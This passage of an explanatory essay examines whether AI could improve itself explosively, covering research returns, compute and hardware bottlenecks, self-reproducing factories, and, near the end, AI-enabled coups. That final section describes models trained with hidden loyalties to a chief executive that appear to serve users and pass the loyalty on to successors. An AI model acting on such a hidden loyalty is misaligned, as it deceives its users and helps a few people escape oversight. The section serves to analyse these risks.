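| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at the frontier | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 |

Research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year, and no company publishes how much of its research spending goes on running agents. If effort had only doubled each year, a threefold improvement in algorithms would give an r of about 1.6. The published figures are therefore compatible with both a loop that slows down and one that speeds up. They also come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, and r could change once machines do it.

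Ord points out that whether growth eventually runs away depends on how hard improvements are to find at every later level of the software, including levels nobody has reached. Even with better data, measuring r over a few years would give evidence about what comes next but couldn't confirm or rule out an explosion.

### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so adding AI researchers may not increase research proportionately, contrary to what the simple model assumes. In 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's compute for research and development went on final training runs and the rest on experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company with a million AI researchers and the same chips as before would have a very long queue of experiments waiting to run.

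Suppose research effort depends one-third on researchers and two-thirds on experimental compute. This would roughly fit an estimate that researchers' pay made up a third of the cost of training a frontier model, if companies divide their spending sensibly. If experimental compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research effort by only 26%. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3, rather than above 1.

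The usual reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If A doubles, researchers can train the same test model on half as many chips. If this were true of all experiments, the extra researchers would have enough compute, and the threshold would go back to 1. AI researchers who were better than people might also learn more from each experiment, or become able to predict from small models how a large one would behave.

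This disagreement depends mainly on whether experiments can stay the same size while the models that companies release get bigger. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers have to test them at close to full size and no longer save computing power. There is some evidence for this, since algorithms seem to have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier and 1.5 at small scale, which suggests that some improvements only help large models.

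Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this as a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the compute used to train it, A is the quality of its algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A any further does nothing. AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but nobody would have enough compute to benefit from them. Real algorithms are probably not like this, but some weaker form of the effect seems likely.

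Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. The possibility that extra researchers can't make up for it is probably the most serious objection to a loop that runs on software alone, since AI companies are already short of chips.

### Research can't be split up without limit

Two laboratories that do the same experiment learn little more than one. The model allows for some duplication by letting λ be less than 1, but it assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are.

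The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. It can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team, because they have to identify a possible improvement, make the change, test it, and repeat this several times. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop it first.

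Trammell argues that the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. He calls these tools parallelisation technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many agents work together on a project. If such tools improved at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grew, the limit wouldn't matter. If they improved more slowly than that but faster than the software itself, there would still be an explosion, but it would take longer. If they improved only just fast enough to keep growth steady, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

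AI research has this problem in two forms. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips doesn't shorten the run beyond a certain point. And a million researchers are only useful if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

The main reply is that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, can read each other's code and records, and don't need years of training. They may also get cleverer, which would speed up research even if their number stayed the same. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

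Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, so his argument is mostly about timing. He also proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see at what point adding agents stops helping. The results would be valuable because almost nobody has studied this limit.

### The unautomated part sets the pace

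In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how much faster a task can get when only part of it speeds up. The formula, now known as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and machines take over 80 days' worth of the work. If the machines work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if they work instantly, the 20 days of human work remain, so 80% automation gives at most a fivefold speedup.

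*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses the same arithmetic to compare automating half of AI research to doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% to having ten times as many. These would be large one-off gains, which would keep growing only if the human share kept shrinking.

The human share of the work might well keep shrinking. If it halved each year, from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the greatest possible gain from automating the rest would rise from five times to ten and then to twenty. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Companies could also reorganise research to need less human work, for example by having agents try a hundred ideas instead of asking an experienced researcher which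 is best. But that would use more compute, so research would be limited by a shortage of chips instead of a shortage of judgement.

Amdahl's law is therefore a strong reason to expect only moderate gains while people still do a significant part of the work, but it is no reason to think that people will keep doing that part.

A similar limit applies to the software itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI agents can improve only one of them. Even if they cut its compute to zero, training would still use half as much compute as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up progress by improving the parts it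 can, until improving those parts further has little effect.

### Each generation takes time

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can do any research. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and argues that it matters more than people had realised.

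He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

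Ord shows that infinite growth in finite time requires generation times to shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and capabilities to grow without limit. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, even a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. The size of each improvement hardly matters, since even a loop with tiny and shrinking gains can meet both conditions.

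Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, but this improves only a small part of the system, so the gains probably run out quickly. Better pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography would take decades. So Ord thinks infinite growth is much less likely than the standard models suggest.

Progress could still be very fast even though the objection rules out infinity. If each doubling in the earlier example, where r is 1.2 and β is 1, is one trip round the loop, and no trip can take less than a month, the first 13 doublings take about 39 months. After that the software doubles every month, which makes it about 4,000 times better each year until it reaches some other limit. Ord himself warns that even if automation only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

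Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related conclusion with a different model. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. His version compares how much a gain in AI capability helps later research with how much harder that gain makes the next one. Above 1, a small advantage grows with each development cycle, and below 1 it fades. But the length of the cycle limits how quickly the advantage can grow. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage can at most double every six months, even with unlimited staff and compute.

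In Burtsev's model, adding chips or people can speed up progress without raising the number above 1. A company could therefore improve its models rapidly without a self-amplifying loop, or have such a loop before anyone noticed. A whole industry could also be self-amplifying even if no single company were, because companies learn from each other.

### Friction

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that AI has become central to AI development, but in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) he argues that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff. He says a true self-improvement loop has to meet three conditions: models keep producing better models, each new model brings a larger improvement than the last, and the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert thinks friction will keep the loop from meeting these conditions, because the more agents and compute a company uses,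 the more of their work is lost or repeated. He expects that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

The companies' own reports contain evidence of friction, such as the bottleneck in reviewing code. But developers can use AI to reduce friction, as Anthropic did with its automated reviewer. In the growth model, duplicated work lowers λ and makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. For Lambert's forecast to be right, friction would have to grow about as fast as the agents' abilities. This is plausible, and he may have seen it happen, but nobody has measured it yet.

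Whether progress follows a straight line also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. That scale is logarithmic, so a steady rise means that the odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. People who disagree about whether AI progress will be linear may therefore still agree about what AI will be able to do.

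### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself. They multiply three quantities:

- r, the returns to research, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort increases when AI models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5

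For progress to accelerate by itself, the product of these quantities has to be above 1. Nobody has measured the middle one, so they calculate that it would have to be about 0.15 (1 ÷ 6.5). They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model that scores one point higher than its predecessor would therefore have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

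They then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made programmers any faster. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported that AI lets them produce about four times as much. If that gain was spread evenly over the 16 points, it was about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

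This suggests AI was below the threshold over that period. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, and AI helps with only some of what research requires. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2–4% per point.

But the threshold is as uncertain as the gains. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, then r is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and a fourfold gain would be enough to reach it. That requires the highest estimates of both algorithmic progress and productivity, so the gains probably fall short of the threshold, but not by much.

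The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. It probably wouldn't have allowed this if the agents weren't useful. Two co-authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, describe the calculation as very loose in their note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

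Even if the loop sped up by itself, it might improve only some of AI's abilities. The loop needs AI systems to be good at improving algorithms, and they could be excellent at that without getting better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. Progress might be very rapid in software and mathematics, where computers can check the results, and slow in messier fields where models lack good data.

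### Adding money and other industries

All the calculations so far keep the number of chips fixed. But a company with a better AI model earns more money and buys more chips, which helps it develop the next one. Davidson and colleagues include this loop in an economic model where research in one industry also makes research in others more productive. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback through chip purchases and the feedback between industries together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

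A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years if machines do all software research, even with machines doing only 5% of the work in other sectors. But fully automated software research doesn't exist yet, so the simulation isn't a forecast that a singularity will happen by a certain date. Ord's argument about generation times also applies, because money only helps after somebody has built data centres and chip factories, which takes years.

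The economic loop already works inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, but it is still weak elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Politics could also weaken the loop. Local opposition led American companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues consider whether the economy might be too small to keep funding the growth in AI research, which has relied heavily on investors.

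### What researchers and companies expect

In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. People at these companies can see unreleased models, which makes their opinions worth knowing, but they also benefit when investors believe them. Neither statement is a forecast that progress will speed up by itself, since an AI system could build its successor without building it any faster.

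Forecasters have been more cautious about acceleration. In a small study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) estimated the chance that effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. They made these forecasts before most of the progress in agents that AI companies reported in 2026, so their estimates might be higher now.

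For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

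Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be the harder part to automate. Two of them thought that having ideas was easy but recognising the good ones was difficult. A PhD student pointed out that people often can't tell that an idea will change a field until it does, so there may be little for a model to learn from.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some academics said talking about an intelligence explosion could make a person look like a crackpot. Selection also contributes to the difference, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies that promise it.

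Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in the subject than most. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, accepts that recursive improvement could in principle produce growth that leads to a singularity. But it notes that friction in natural systems normally slows such growth long before then, giving an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. It also points out that AI is progressing fast without any self-sustaining loop. Cheaper chips, greater investment and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by about ten each year, which would amount to a ten-billion-fold increase if it continued for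 a decade.

Sceptics usually argue that progress faces limits. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued that diminishing returns and other constraints prevent the sudden arrival of systems beyond human understanding. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that progress will follow a series of S-curves, stalling until people find a new approach and then speeding up for a while. Both views are compatible with AI continuing to improve and with machines doing most of the research.

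A researcher at one of the leading companies told Field and colleagues that both sides tended to imagine the loop as something that nobody has today and somebody will one day get working. It seemed "much more gradual" to this researcher.

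## Could machines also make the machines they run on?

AI software can be copied in seconds, but it runs on chips. People still mine the materials for those chips, manufacture and install them, keep them supplied with electricity and replace them when they fail. A loop that improved only software would eventually reach the limit of what the existing chips could do. To go further without people, machines would have to do the physical work too. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that a machine can, in principle, build a copy of itself. Nobody has come close to building an industrial machine that can do this, mainly because every industrial machine depends on so many others.

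### How a machine could copy itself

People used to argue that a machine could never make anything as complicated as itself, just as a factory can make cars but no number of cars can make a factory. Another objection was that a machine would need a complete description of itself to work from. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) discusses both objections.

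The mathematician John von Neumann answered them in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. The machine has three components:

- A, a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes
- B, a copier, which duplicates any instructions without interpreting them
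- C, a controller, which operates the other two in the right order

Call the three together D, and let I<sub>D</sub> be the instructions for building D. The machine reproduces as follows:

1. C makes A follow I<sub>D</sub>, which produces a second D.
2. C makes B copy I<sub>D</sub>.
3. C inserts the copy into the second D and releases it.

The machine has to both follow the instructions and copy them. If it only followed them, the new machine would have no instructions and could not reproduce. If it only copied them, it would produce a second set of instructions but no new machine. There is no endless regress because I<sub>D</sub> describes A, B and C but not itself. The copier doesn't need a description of the instructions because it copies them directly.

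Cells treat DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann compared his instructions to a gene five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

Copying the instructions also allows improvement. If somebody changes them, the constructor builds a different machine, and the copier passes the change on to later generations. An error in the description of D would usually stop the machine from reproducing. But if the instructions also described an additional product, an error in that part would change the product without affecting reproduction. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann wanted this inherited variation because he thought mere copying was trivial and that even crystals could do it.

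An AI model already has something like B, because any computer can copy its parameters. Agents can also change their own code and pass the changes on, as in the AIDE² experiment. But no AI system has anything like A for the chips it runs on.

Von Neumann's proof also assumes that the machine is supplied with ready-made parts. The more complicated those parts are, the less impressive the reproduction is. The NASA report gives the example of a robot that could "reproduce" very easily because it only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

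### A factory that builds factories

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara in California tried to design a machine that could copy itself without a supply of ready-made parts. The team proposed sending a 100-ton "seed" factory to the Moon, where it would make copies of itself from lunar soil.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe one version. Robots would dig up soil and melt some of it into paving slabs for the factory floor. A chemical section would extract metals and other materials, a fabrication section would turn these into parts, and an assembly section would put the parts together. A roof of solar cells would provide electricity. After a year of setup, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components every year.

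Freitas and Zachary calculated that if factories also helped each other build new ones, output would reach about a million tons a year after ten years and exceed 4 billion after eighteen, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. They called their figures for the factory's components crude estimates and presented the design as a proof of principle.

The team expected people to keep improving the design from Earth, so even a factory that could reproduce would not have developed itself. The practical difficulty was closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can supply without outside help. Freitas and Zachary separate closure of matter, energy and information. Information closure means the system can direct all the work itself.

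Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90–96% closure was possible for particular products, though those factories did not copy themselves. The remaining 4–10%, likely to include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, became known as "vitamins" because the factory would need them in small amounts and could not make them. The NASA team thought it might be cheaper to import 5–10% from Earth than to try for complete closure.

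The team also planned a series of demonstrations on Earth. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to make another copy. The next robot would make other products as well. A later system would start from metal bars and sheets, so it would need to make its own fabrication machines. The final one would start from ore. The team expected the last two steps to be much harder. NASA never built the lunar factory.

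### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Some materials are scarce in the ground. Freitas and Zachary calculate how much soil the factory must process to get enough of an element for each kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share extracted × share of the element in the soil)

The soil of the Moon's dark plains is about 13.2% iron. If the factory extracted 93% of each element, it would need about 5 kg of soil to make a kilogram of machinery that was 60% iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a kilogram of machinery that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kg of soil.

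Freitas and Zachary tried three lists of materials, and for each one, processing 2–14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery was enough for 90% closure. Complete closure took 45 kg for a design that used 18 elements, but 2,984 kg for one that used the 84 elements in American industry. Engineers can therefore make closure easier by designing machines from common materials, though those machines would presumably do some jobs less well.

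Parts cause a different problem. If a factory can't make a ball bearing, it needs a machine that can, and that machine may contain other parts that the factory can't make. Suppose a factory lacks 1,000 kinds of part, and providing each one creates a need for another 0.5 on average. The designers must then provide 2,000 kinds in total (1,000 + 500 + 250 + …). The total rises to 10,000 if each creates a need for another 0.9, and the list never ends if each creates a need for one or more.

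Chips are probably the hardest parts for machines to make on their own. They weigh almost nothing, but making advanced ones takes lithography machines that only ASML can build. Freitas and Zachary point out that the world's industrial economy makes all the machines it uses. But it does so with the help of billions of people, and nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

### What 96% closure would mean

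Imports would grow as fast as the factories did. Suppose each 100-ton factory builds one copy of itself a year and can make 96% of the copy's mass. Every new factory then needs 4 tons of imports. The last column of the table shows what happens if Earth can send only 100 tons a year, enough for 25 new factories.

| Year | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports needed that year (tons) | Factories with 100 tons of imports a year |
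|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 256 | 82 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 157 |

For five years the limit makes no difference, and an observer might think the system was reproducing without trouble. After that, growth depends on how fast Earth can make and send vitamins. The example leaves out spare parts, which would use up some of the imports.

Higher closure would delay the limit. At 99%, each new factory would need only 1 ton of imports, so 100 tons would allow 100 new factories a year. But the delay would be only two years, because two more doublings quadruple the imports needed. An industry on Earth whose robots made nearly everything except chips would face the same limit unless chip production grew as fast as the number of robots.

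### Robots building robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, apply the idea of self-reproducing industry to the Earth in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect advanced AI to speed up physical production in three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year.
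3. Very small machines build things with near-atomic precision and eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

To see how the doubling time could be a year or two, suppose a robot costs $300,000, including its share of the factories, mines and power stations that support it. If it works 6,000 hours a year and each hour's work is worth $25, it produces $150,000 of work a year. Ignoring repairs and materials, that would pay for another robot in two years, or in one year if the total cost per robot fell by half. For comparison, a world economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

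The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the robots' earnings can buy whatever the next robots need. One robot can use its earnings to order chips, but a billion can't unless there are enough chip factories. Robots would also have to be able to do nearly all physical work, including the maintenance and improvisation that keep factories running.

The American war effort of the 1940s supports the first stage to some extent. The United States built about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, while total industrial production only roughly doubled. Aircraft production grew so much faster because factories and workers switched to it from other work, which an economy as a whole cannot do.

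The third stage is the most speculative. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves, some in under an hour. But they find their nutrients ready-made, much like the parts in von Neumann's reservoir, so they don't show that engineers could make tiny machines that build computers from raw minerals.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that industry would change so quickly, even with very capable AI. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed at which people and organisations adapt limits how fast a technology spreads. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit them. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that AI would do the reorganising. AI would help with planning, but a new building would still need permits, materials and time.

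Genewein and colleagues make no predictions about general robotics in their report, but they note that compute, regulation and AI's ways of acting on the physical world will all matter greatly.

### Robots and automated laboratories

In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where industrial robots would make other robots, with about 100 supervisory staff. Freitas and Zachary reported that the company expected the plant to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce, even after it expanded. But the plant still bought materials and components from elsewhere, so a nearly unstaffed factory could have low closure.

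The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. Companies installed 542,000 robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. Most industrial robots do a narrow set of movements, such as welding or lifting, in places that engineers have arranged to suit them.

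Robots now work in less predictable places too, but people still do most of the work of improving them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on robots that learn from their own experience. People still collect and review most of the training data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and decide which updates to keep. The survey found no robot that met its definition of physical recursive self-improvement, which requires each new method of improving the robot to do better than the last when both start from the same point with the same experience and budget.

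Testing is a major reason progress is slow. You can rerun a program from exactly the same starting point, but after a robot's attempt somebody has to put the objects back, and the robot may break something or hurt a person. Results also vary between attempts, so it takes about 435 attempts with each robot to reliably tell one that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. At two minutes an attempt, including resetting the objects, testing one small improvement takes 29 hours. Simulators are much faster but only approximate what happens when a robot touches something.

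Automated laboratories do better because the work is more repetitive. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, which uses robots to mix and heat powders, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who reanalysed the data concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots carried out the experiments, but the software misinterpreted some of the measurements, a mistake that is hard to catch without experts.

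In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. The model tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and reduced the cost by about 40%. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. This is good evidence that a model can improve a physical process when the laboratory can measure the result quickly, but much weaker evidence about slow processes such as chipmaking.

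### Designing chips and building the factories

AI has made small improvements to the chips and software used for later AI systems. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best, had removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in a forthcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve also sped up one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, cutting total training time by 1%.

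Engineers checked the circuit, and a foundry had to make the chip. Even if AI designed an entire processor in a day, the first samples would take months to make. If existing factories were full, somebody would have to build a new one.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took just under two years on average from the start of construction to production, not counting planning and choosing a site. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began producing chips there in volume at the end of 2024.

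Getting electricity can take even longer. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to completion, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Companies can avoid some of the wait. xAI said it built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building and mobile gas turbines. But it bought the chips and turbines from other companies, which took up existing manufacturing capacity.

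AI could shorten some of these delays by planning construction better or preparing permit applications faster, though the applications may still wait in the same queue. Better software could keep AI progress going in the meantime. If software improvements ran out, the time to build factories would become the generation time in Ord's argument, and each round of improvement would take years.

### Does improving software count?

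Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, objected in an email to Live Science that a self-improving AI system would have to improve its own training and hardware, and "test it exhaustively in real world settings".

Training is the easiest requirement to meet. Agents can already carry out whole post-training projects, though people still choose the starting model and the test.

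The hardware requirement seems too strict as a definition. A system that made its successors more efficient on the same chips would be improving itself, and its progress could compound. Requiring new hardware makes more sense for claims that improvement could continue indefinitely, because existing chips can only do so many calculations a second. It also makes sense for claims that technology as a whole could develop itself, since software is only a small part of technology.

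How much real-world testing a system needs depends on its purpose. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof entirely on a computer. But a model meant to run a chemical plant or repair power lines could score well in simulation and fail on the job, much as A-Lab's software misjudged its own materials. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AI to overcome the existing barriers, and told Der Spiegel (2026) that things would get exciting when AI "leaves the world behind the screens".

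### When people do the physical work

An AI system might not need robots if it could hire people. It could design a chip, pay a foundry to make it, rent space in a data centre and tell technicians where to plug everything in. Nvidia already works somewhat like this, designing chips and paying other companies to manufacture them. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage also depends on AI directing human workers.

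Freitas and Zachary considered the opposite arrangement, in which workers on Earth would control machines that did the physical work on the Moon. They also suggested that people might live in the factory and help it reproduce. Butler similarly compared machines to plants that need bees to reproduce.

AI progress could still compound if people did the physical work, but Bentley's objection would hold against a claim of full autonomy, because manufacturing and maintenance are part of development. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that autonomous self-improvement can depend partly on human infrastructure, but they insist that anyone claiming it must specify how much people do and where.

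The kind of work people do also matters. A technician who replaces a faulty server by following steps on a screen adds labour but makes few decisions. A process engineer who works out why half the chips in a batch have failed relies on tacit knowledge and may solve a problem that the AI could not have described. If an AI system depends on many such engineers, it is hard to say that the technology is developing itself, even if the AI writes every instruction. As AI learned to diagnose these failures, the engineers' role would become more like the technician's.

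Hiring people would not remove the delays in building factories and power stations, and might lengthen them if there were too few skilled workers. The AI system would also depend on people being willing to keep working for it. If every supplier refused to work with it, its existing chips would probably last for several years, so it could keep improving its software, but with fewer working chips each year.

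## What could a small group do if it no longer needed other people's skills?

Human leaders depend on other people's willingness to work for them, as would an AI system that hired people to do its physical work. Generals need soldiers, governments need officials and companies need staff, and any of these people can refuse an order, resign or tell outsiders what is going on. This limits what leaders can do even where the law doesn't, but machines that could do everyone's work would remove that limit.

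### Four days in Berlin

On 13 March 1920, about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin to overthrow the German government, which had ordered their brigade to disband. They declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor. Most of the army's commanders would not fight fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled. But trade unions called a general strike, which millions joined, and Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Senior officials ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not pay out money on his orders. He gave up on 17 March.

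Kapp had enough men to take the capital, but he needed far more people to run the country, and they refused to work for him. An earlier refusal had helped him, because commanders who would not fire on his men let them into the city. The need for cooperation can therefore protect a democracy or another kind of government, depending on which one enough people are prepared to defend.

### Soldiers and staff who always obey

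Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power without relying on other people's skills. They mean AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuading and planning, and robots that can replace soldiers. No such systems existed when they wrote. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

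One danger is that an AI workforce could be openly loyal to its leader and obey completely, without anyone having plotted this. In one scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers say this would slow the work. In another, a country under threat hurries to buy robot soldiers that must follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first.

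That ranking is hard to settle. In a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may have only the information its commander gave it. Human soldiers have the same difficulty, but thousands of them will reach different conclusions, and a plotter can't be sure how many will go along. Copies of one AI system would probably all reach the same conclusion, and a leader with his own copy could test arguments on it in private until one worked.

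Davidson and colleagues also worry about hidden loyalties, which could spread through AI development step by step:

1. A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with agents that obey only him.
2. He has them train the next model to favour his interests while appearing to serve its users.
3. That model helps design its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. Other organisations, including the armed forces, buy systems that the company's models designed.

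The third danger is that a few people could be the only ones with access to the strongest AI. Companies already use new models for months before releasing them, and some staff use versions without the usual safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict dangerous abilities more tightly over time, but think a chief executive or head of state could demand an exception.

To show how large an advantage this could be, they estimate how many copies of a human-level AI system the largest company could run in 2030. They assume its chips will do about 10<sup>23</sup> calculations a second, and use estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. This gives between one million and ten billion copies. Even a million copies running around the clock would work as many hours as about five million people, compared with the roughly 20 million people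 who do research and development worldwide.

This estimate is a poor guide to what will happen in 2030, because the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000 and it assumes that AI gets as much useful thought from each computation as a brain does. Still, the danger doesn't depend on AI being cleverer than people, since that many AIs of ordinary human ability would be enough to replace a large organisation.

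A coup may not require a large force. Davidson and colleagues report that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because other troops did not intervene. Mature democracies have rarely had coups, since soldiers there are loyal to elected institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues fear that this protection would not carry over to machines.

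### Can 100 people do the work of 1,000?

Anthropic says that 100 people are increasingly able to do what used to take 1,000, because each of them will direct many AI agents. Anthropic thinks that if machines take over most of AI development while people still set its direction, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

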